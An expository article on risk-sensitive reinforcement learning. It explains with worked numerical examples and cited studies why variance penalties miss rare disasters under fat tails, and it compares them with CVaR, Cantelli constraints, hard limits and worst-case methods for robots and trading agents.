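An agent that learns from samples may also never see the disaster. If it tries the disaster gamble 1,000 times, the probability that it sees no disaster is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. In that case it estimates a mean of 10.1 and a variance of zero, for a score of 10.1 at every β. This is higher than both the coin flip's true score of 10 − 100β and the 9.9 that the agent will probably estimate for the windfall gamble. The disaster gamble looks best because its usual return is slightly higher to make up for the disaster.

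If the disaster occurs once in the 1,000 runs, the estimated variance is about 1,000, ten times too high. The sample variance is right on average, but with 1,000 runs it can't be close to the true value of 100. Reducing its standard error to 5% of the true variance takes about 4 million runs, compared with 800 for normally distributed returns. If no disaster occurs in 1,000 runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3 in 1,000. A loss of this size at that frequency would mean a true variance of almost 3,000.

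The effect of a disaster on an agent's running estimate of the variance can also fade. If the estimate moves 1% of the way towards each new squared deviation, the disaster raises it from zero to about 10,000. If the agent keeps taking the gamble, the estimate falls back to about 1 after 900 more runs without a disaster.

Training can make the problem worse because it favors policies whose losses have not yet shown up. For example, a gambler bets 1 on a fair coin, doubles the bet after each loss, and stops after a win or ten losses in a row. The gambler wins 1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and otherwise loses 1,023. The true variance is 1,023, but 100 runs have a 91% chance of producing only wins. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) limited their trading agent's leverage to prevent such doubling strategies.

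Geibel and Wysotzki replaced the variance in the objective with the probability of ending in an error state, such as a helicopter crash. But García and Fernández point out that an agent using temporal-difference learning to estimate this probability still has to visit the error states repeatedly.

### Fat tails

The disaster gamble has only one possible disaster. In other processes, losses come in all sizes, and the largest ones dominate the variance. A common model of such a fat tail makes the probability of a loss above x proportional to x⁻ᵃ when x is large, where a is the tail index. With a = 3, a loss above 2x is one-eighth as likely as a loss above x.

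The variance is finite only if a is greater than 2. Otherwise, losses become rarer too slowly to offset the growth of their squares. Estimating the variance well takes an even thinner tail, because the standard error of a sample variance depends on fourth powers of the losses, whose average is finite only if a is greater than 4. Between 2 and 4, the sample variance still converges, but its typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 2/a)) for n runs:

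| Tail index | Variance | Data needed to make the error ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | Finite | 100 times as much |
| 3 | Finite | 1,000 times as much |
| 2.5 | Finite | 100,000 times as much |
| 2 or less | Infinite | No amount is enough |

Bounded rewards keep the variance of a finite run finite, but the variance can then depend mostly on the bound. Suppose losses start at 1 and have a tail index of 1.5, and the designer caps them:

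| Cap | How often a loss reaches the cap | Mean loss | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 runs | 2.80 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million runs | 2.98 | 388 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion runs | 3.00 | 3,988 |

The last two rows differ only in runs where the loss exceeds 10,000. An agent that trains for 100,000 runs has a 90% chance of never encountering such a run, so its data would usually be identical under both caps, even though the true variance under one is ten times that under the other.

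Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that trained agents can exceed a cost limit far more often than a normal distribution would imply. In two simulated tasks, they trained agents to keep the total cost of a run below a limit, which ended up 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the mean cost. Under a normal distribution, the violation rates would be about one in a billion and one in ten million. The actual rates were about 0.2% and 1.1%, or roughly 2 million and 30,000 times higher. Cantelli's inequality gives upper bounds of 2.6% and 3.8%, which are well above the actual rates.

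### What changes between a portfolio and a robot

In *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), Akella, Dixit and colleagues trace the use of mean-variance methods in robotics to Markowitz's portfolio model. They favor measures that depend only on the worst outcomes. Several features of investing make variance a more reasonable measure of risk there than in accident prevention.

An investor can buy a hundredth of the disaster gamble and a hundredth of each of 99 others like it. If the gambles are independent, the total still has a mean of 10, but its variance falls to 1 and each disaster costs only about 10. A robot can't split its risk of a crash into many small stakes in this way.

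An investor can also recover from most losses. García and Fernández note that many risky tasks are not ergodic, meaning that the agent can't always get from one state to another. A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't take off again. If the bad outcome of the disaster gamble destroys the robot, the robot has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 runs, even though the variance of each run is still 100. If the robot could otherwise have made another 100,000 runs, its owner also loses a million in future returns, which the −990 doesn't include. Treating the robot's whole working life as one run would include the lost returns, but not harm to anyone else.

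To include such harm, the designer has to put a number on it. For their robot deposits, Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are monetary. This works for repairs but not for deaths, which money can't undo. The variance is also very sensitive to the number chosen. If an accident has a probability of one in a million, valuing it at 10 million instead of 1 million raises its expected cost from 1 to 10 and its contribution to the variance from 1 million to 100 million.

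If the reward leaves out a harm, a variance penalty can make that harm more likely. Suppose a delivery robot's reward depends only on when it arrives. Slowing down for pedestrians makes its arrival times vary, so the penalty favors a robot that doesn't slow down, and a higher β strengthens this effect. Adding a cost for near-collisions would help, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs to produce safe behavior can turn into "cost function hacking". They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) on the irrational behavior that careless adjustments can cause.

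Investors have long price records, but even these can miss rare events. If a crash happens on one day in 10,000 on average, there is a 61% chance that twenty years of daily prices, about 5,000 observations, will not include one. Robots often have less relevant data. Akella and colleagues describe a rescue robot that uses past experiments to decide how much ground to treat as unsafe, but those experiments may not resemble a real disaster site. If the safety margin is too small, the robot may get stuck, and if it is too large, the robot may waste time looking for another route while a victim waits.

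Some of what robotics has borrowed from finance avoids these objections. Majumdar and Pavone report that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014. Value at risk is the loss that only a chosen fraction of cases exceed.

### When less variance means fewer accidents

A variance penalty does give large losses extra weight if the designer knows about them. A loss L with a small probability p lowers the mean by pL and adds about βpL² to the penalty, so the agent gives the loss about 1 + βL times the weight it has in the mean alone. At β = 0.01, a loss of 1,000 gets about 11 times the weight. An agent that maximizes expected return prefers the disaster gamble, with mean 10, to a certain 9.5. The mean-variance agent scores the gamble at 9 and takes the 9.5. It would also reject the coin flip, but a designer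 who mainly wants to avoid the disaster may accept that.

Reducing ordinary variation can also prevent accidents that begin as small deviations. Suppose a car's distance from the center of its lane is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, and the car leaves the lane on one side at 1.5 meters. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.3 meters puts the edge five standard deviations away instead of three, which makes departures about 4,700 times rarer. The size of this gain depends on the normal distribution. Cantelli's bound, which doesn't assume one, falls only from 10% to 3.8%. Steadier steering also doesn't prevent a collision with a pedestrian whom the sensors miss. Wang and Chapman suggest a different measure for collisions and near-collisions, the maximum acceleration that people experience.

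Tangri and Calliess make the strongest recent case for using variance to control rare violations. To keep the probability of exceeding a cost limit ℓ at or below ε, their agent requires a mean cost of at most ℓ and

(1/ε − 1) × variance of the cost ≤ (ℓ − mean cost)².

By Cantelli's inequality, any policy that satisfies both conditions meets the target. At ε = 2%, the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. They compared their method with several others in three simulated tasks, repeating each experiment 30 times. The table shows the average violation rates and rewards over the second half of training for their method and for CVaR-CPO, a comparable method that limits CVaR:

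| Task | Violations, Cantelli | Violations, CVaR | Reward, Cantelli | Reward, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with limited energy | 0.2% | 3.8% | 81 | 123 |
| Navigating around hazards | 1.1% | 1.5% | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Crossing an icy grid | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The Cantelli method kept violations within 2% in all repetitions of the walking task and in 87% of repetitions in each of the other tasks. CVaR-CPO never did so in the walking task, but it matched the 87% in the navigation task. The lower violation rates came with less reward. In the first two tasks, every repetition of the Cantelli method slightly violated its own constraint, and most still met the 2% target only because Cantelli's inequality overstates the risk.

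The Cantelli constraint's advantage in estimation comes from using more of the data. A CVaR estimate uses only the worst fraction ε of N runs, so the variance of its error, divided by the square of the quantity being estimated, grows like 1/(εN) as ε shrinks. The Cantelli constraint uses every run with a nonzero cost. If f is the fraction of such runs, the corresponding figure is 1/(fN), which doesn't depend on ε. This helps when costs build up in almost every run, as energy use does. If cost arises only in a disaster that happens once in 10,000 runs, f is 1/10,000 and the advantage disappears.

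Frequent costs aren't enough either, because the result also assumes a fixed upper bound on the ratio of the average fourth power of the cost to the square of the average squared cost. If an ordinary run costs 1 and a disaster costs 1,001, this ratio is nearly 10,000. The error then stays bounded as ε shrinks, but the bound is enormous. The method is therefore best suited to violations that are extreme versions of ordinary behavior.

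Panda and colleagues make the more modest claim that variance and CVaR address different concerns. Their case for using variance in manufacturing doesn't depend on variance preventing disasters.

### Tail averages, hard limits and worst cases

Other criteria do distinguish among the three gambles, but the result depends on how far into the tail they reach:

| Criterion | Coin flip | Disaster gamble | Windfall gamble |
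|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance, β = 0.01 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Average of the worst 5% (CVaR) | 0 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Average of the worst 1% (CVaR) | 0 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% (CVaR) | 0 | −90 | 9.9 |
| Probability of a return below −100 | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Worst return | 0 | −990 | 9.9 |

CVaR at the 5% level ranks the disaster gamble far above the coin flip, because the worst 5% of runs consists almost entirely of returns of 10.1. The gamble ranks below the coin flip only at levels below about 1%, where CVaR has the same data problem as variance. With 1,000 runs, the average of the worst 0.1% is the return of the single worst run, which is 10.1 with probability 0.90.

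CVaR can also take a lot of computation to optimize. Wang and Chapman report that optimizing it for a simulated stormwater system took 136 hours on 30 processor cores, compared with 10 minutes for exponential utility. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) argues that CVaR can be too conservative. However, in one of its maze tasks, replacing the expected value with CVaR raised the success rate from 38% to 54%, although success rates are a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters.

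Pérez Mendoza and Godin try to get around the shortage of tail data by extrapolating from moderately bad runs. They choose a threshold loss u and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it. The distribution has a scale c and a shape ξ, where a positive ξ corresponds to a tail index of 1/ξ. If a fraction q of runs exceed u, the average of the worst fraction ε is approximately

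u + (c/(1 − ξ)) × [1 + ((q/ε)^ξ − 1)/ξ].

The estimate is sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. With u = 0, q = 1, c = 2 and ε = 1%, the estimate is 48 for ξ = 0.4 and 31 for ξ = 0.3. The fitting method sets ξ to ½ minus a positive quantity, so the fitted tail index is always above 2, and the method can't detect a tail fat enough to make the variance infinite.

They tested the idea on a simulated seller of a call option, who owes the buyer any amount by which the stock price ends above 140. The price starts at 100 and occasionally jumps. The seller trades the stock daily for 63 days to offset the possible debt. They trained two otherwise identical neural networks, one on the ordinary estimate of CVaR at the 0.1% level and the other on the extrapolated estimate. On 100,000 new price paths, both gained an average of 1.31 and had similar large losses. On 3,000 paths chosen for payouts in the top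 0.1%, extrapolation reduced the average loss from 17.5 to 10.0 and the largest from 114 to 84.

The advantage persisted when training used 50,000 paths instead of 400,000. Even then, about 50 of the training paths were in the worst 0.1%, and the simulator included the jumps from the start. The simulated prices have finite moments of every order, so the test didn't include a fat tail of the kind described above. Before the disaster occurs, extrapolation wouldn't help with the disaster gamble, because there are no moderately bad runs to extrapolate from.

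A hard limit on the probability of an accident suits events that either happen or don't, such as collisions, but it doesn't account for how bad the accident is. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one option has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, and another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in both cases. Value at risk at the 30% level ranks the second option as better, because 1.99 is less than 2.

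Constraints can also address irreversibility directly. García and Fernández describe a method by Moldovan and Abbeel that allows only policies under which the agent can still return to its starting state with a chosen probability. A helicopter could then try an unfamiliar maneuver only if it could probably recover. The agent needs to know enough about the dynamics to tell which states it could not leave.

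Worst-case methods choose the policy whose worst outcome is best. In an example by Heger that García and Fernández reproduce, doing so lowers the average return by 1 and raises the worst return by 266. But these methods ignore probability, so they would reject the disaster gamble even if the disaster happened once in a trillion runs. As Majumdar and Pavone put it, a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Wang and Chapman note the approach's success in aerospace and consider it suitable when engineers can put reliable, stable bounds on disturbances and the resulting policy isn't too cautious to use.

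A worst-case agent that learns only from experience can still miss the disaster, because with probability 0.90 the worst return it sees in 1,000 runs of the gamble is 10.1. García and Fernández argue that an agent in a high-risk environment can't avoid every dangerous state without outside knowledge, because when it explores at random it has to reach a state to learn that the state is dangerous. They describe agents that start from a teacher's demonstrations or ask for advice during training. An agent learning to fly a helicopter, for example, can learn from an expert pilot's flights before it tries its own actions.
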